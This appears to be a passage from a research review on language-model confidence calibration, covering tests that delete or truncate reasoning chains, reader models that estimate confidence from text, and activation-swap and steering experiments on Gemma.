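Written doubts may be useful even if the test gives a null result, since the model may have expressed the same doubts earlier in its reasoning. A positive result doesn't prove that rationales improve the confidence, because a model might follow any rationale an experimenter inserts but in normal use write only rationales that restate a judgment it has already made. To find out whether rationales help, researchers also need to compare AUROC with and without them.

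None of the papers discussed so far swaps or reverses the rationales of a model trained to write them. The closest test removes RLCR's analysis at test time, but Damani and colleagues did this by changing the instructions, which could also have changed the rest of the model's text.

In their repeated analyses of a fixed answer, the confidences varied less than across complete replies to the same question, but the spread wasn't close to zero. Either the content of an analysis affects the number somewhat, or the number varies because the model samples it at random. Sampling the number several times after a single analysis would show which explanation is right. If it varied as much as it does across different analyses, their content would have little effect.

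### Removing the doubts from a reasoning model's text

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to running a full set of deletion tests, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They studied reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought before answering. These models had no special training in writing uncertainty rationales. The researchers prompted them to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then to choose one of ten confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, rarely wrote about its confidence even when asked, so the researchers inserted an opening sentence to start that part of its reasoning.

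They then edited this model's reasoning on 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence. The first version left out the reasoning about confidence, and the second left out hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". The third left out alternative answers and changes of mind, keeping only the steps that supported the final answer. GPT-4.1 made the second and third edits. The researchers read 100 examples of each version and judged that more than 90% met their requirements.

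| Text the model sees | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the reasoning about confidence made little difference. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a model gets its confidence right mainly by reasoning about the question rather than about its confidence. This weakens the case for generic rationales more than the case for SaySelf-style rationales, which name rival answers and so resemble the alternatives that the researchers removed separately.

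Removing the alternatives increased ECE the most. On TriviaQA, the model was slightly worse calibrated after reading a one-sided case for its answer than with no reasoning. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the extra calibration error probably came from higher confidence. This is good evidence that written alternatives can lower a model's confidence.

There is less evidence that the written alternatives help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 received only the text that came before the reasoning about confidence, so the versions it edited probably lacked that reasoning. If so, the fair comparison is with the second row of the table, where removing the alternatives lowered AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.010 on NonambigQA. The alternatives changed how high the confidence was much more than they changed which answers received higher confidence.

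The hedging phrases show that text can influence a model's stated confidence without helping it rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Without the phrases, the model became overconfident, but AUROC rose on both datasets. On TriviaQA, it almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. It could evidently distinguish many correct answers from incorrect ones without hedging.

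Yoon and colleagues also ran a version of the shortening test. They cut each chain of thought at 11 points, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the chain remained, while ordinary chat models showed no consistent improvement. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point. Its confidence rose when the chain mentioned that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as a possible answer, and rose again when the chain ruled Pericles out.

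The confidence in this example changes as a reader of the text would expect. But cutting a chain short removes computing steps as well as content, and the researchers didn't try replacing the missing text with neutral text of equal length. When they added "Wait," to the end of finished chains to force more reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve, so extra steps alone are not enough.

### How much another model can read from the text

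Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, forced the same R1 model to reason at different lengths on 270 questions. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. On factual questions alone, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 when the average reply grew from about 16 tokens to 223. Accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so the confidence improved for reasons other than better answers.

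Podolak and Verma began with no reasoning, whereas the other study, in which "Wait," failed, extended chains that were already complete. This may explain why the results seem to conflict, since most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens. Podolak and Verma's prompt also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence while it reasoned.

They take the improvement as a sign that the model has no internal confidence it can report directly. On this view, it has to write out possible answers and then summarize how much they differ, much as a researcher does with separate samples. If so, the text should contain everything another reader needs to work out the confidence.

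In one test, GPT-4o-mini read the R1 model's chain of thought, listed the candidate answers, and gave the probability that the R1 model would choose each one. GPT-4o-mini counted as uncertain if it spread those probabilities over several candidates. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.841 for detecting wrong answers, almost the same as the 0.851 for the R1 model's own confidence.

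However, two scores can detect errors equally well and differ on particular questions. The rank correlation between the reader's uncertainty and the model's confidence had a magnitude of only 0.57, so the reader's uncertainty left much of the variation in stated confidence unexplained.

The reader's prompt also had a flaw. It instructed GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to the list, even if the chain never mentioned it. Suppose the correct answer is Paris. If the chain mentions only Paris, the options are Paris and "unknown". If it mentions only Marseille, the options are Marseille, Paris and "unknown". The extra option allows more uncertainty when the answer is wrong, which may have inflated the 0.841.

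Even if a reader could recover the information perfectly from the text, this would show only that the text contains it, not that the model used the text to choose its number. The claim that no internal confidence exists therefore goes well beyond what the experiment shows.

In RLCR's appendix, Damani and colleagues used classifiers to study a similar question in models trained to write uncertainty analyses. They trained one set of classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's replies, with the confidence number removed, and another from the RLVR model's replies, which contain no analysis. The RLCR and RLVR models were about equally accurate, so if the first set of classifiers predicted correctness better, that would suggest that RLCR's text contains useful extra information.

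The result depended on the size of the classifier. With 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers that read RLCR's replies had lower ECE and Brier scores. With 7 billion, the two sets performed about equally well. Apparently a large classifier can find the weak points in a solution without help, while a small one does better when they are listed in the reply. This could matter for human readers too, since many can't check a solution unaided.

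The comparison is confounded because the replies came from two models whose reasoning may differ in other ways. The analysis could also include a remark such as "I am fairly sure", which would reveal the confidence even without the number. Training the classifiers on RLCR's replies with and without the analysis section would avoid the first problem. Neither design can show how the RLCR model itself uses its analysis.

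The 7B result does fit the evidence from *When Words Fall Short*, where a trained judge beat RLCR's stated confidence whether or not it had an analysis to read. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, Xu and colleagues (again, not the SaySelf team) got these results:

| Source of the confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR model's own statement | 0.596 | 0.625 |
| Judge reading RLCR replies | 0.753 | 0.828 |
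| Judge reading RLVR replies | 0.757 | 0.862 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons favoured stated confidence because researchers trained the competing judges too long. In their own runs, further training kept improving the judge's Brier score on questions it had seen but worsened it from 0.184 to 0.258 on unfamiliar datasets.

They describe the judge's advantage as evidence of richer signals in a model's hidden features, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. But the judge is a separate model that reads only the question and the reply, so its hidden features aren't those of the model that answered. The result therefore shows that the visible text holds more information about correctness than the stated confidence does.

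IPoET keeps the judge fixed and trains the answering model with a reward for correct answers, minus the squared error of the judge's score. It then retrains the judge on the new replies and repeats the cycle. AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.800 on HotpotQA and from 0.862 to 0.878 on maths. Part of the gain came while the judge was fixed, so the new replies must have been easier to judge, even though the answering model doesn't have to state a confidence. Reasoning can evidently become more informative about correctness without a separate rationale.

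### Confidence that exists before the rationale

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on the internal state of Gemma 3 27B to test whether the model works out its confidence when asked or has already done so by the end of its answer. They gave the model trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked for a confidence level, with no reasoning allowed.

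Their swap test has the same logic as swapping rationales, but it replaces activations, the numbers a model computes at each position and layer. At the line break just after the answer, they inserted activations from a different question while keeping the original question and answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with equal confidence, and swapping activations one position later had no such effect.

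In another test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the answer's words with an average, which dropped the confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break partly restored the confidence. They conclude that the model computes a confidence automatically as it finishes the answer, stores it at the line break, and retrieves it when asked. This contradicts the claim that a model has no internal confidence to report, at least for Gemma on short factual answers.

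A rationale written after the answer and the stated confidence could therefore both draw on a confidence that already exists. This makes the common-source explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that rationales have no effect on the stated confidence. The experiments couldn't test for that effect because they left out written reasoning. The recovery was also only partial, so other factors may influence the stated confidence.

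Researchers could combine the two kinds of swap on a model trained with SaySelf or RLCR. They would pair a stored confidence from one question with a rationale that implies the opposite, and check which one the model's stated confidence matches. They would also have to prevent the stored confidence from affecting how the model processes the rationale, since the model can draw on earlier activations at each later word.

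A stored confidence can also affect behaviour without any written reason. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with the option of declining to answer. They took the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. Among the questions it answered, accuracy was 59.2% in the low-confidence condition and 53.7% in the high-confidence one, so the shift changed how often it answered much more than how often its answers were right.

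The same study compared stated confidence with confidence calculated from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options. In all four models tested, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. Stated confidence can therefore reflect something the model acts on, even if it is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

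### Whether internal signals are better than words

Internal signals don't always predict correctness well either. In the study of declined questions, a simple classifier using Gemma's activations from just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the answer probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma decides whether to decline based on its confidence, not on hidden knowledge of which answers are right.

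The classifier in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* did much better with a smaller Gemma model, but the two results aren't directly comparable. It read the activations at the end of the answer, when the model had more to evaluate, instead of before the answer. The questions were also open-ended rather than multiple-choice.

Internal signals have a less clear advantage once a model has learned to state its confidence, since the RLCR model's stated confidence easily beat a linear probe of the RLVR model's final layer. The probe may have missed signals in the middle layers, where the swaps and pushes in Gemma had their strongest effects. Training for correctness alone may instead have weakened the signal in the RLVR model, since Li and colleagues got good results from Llama's final layer.
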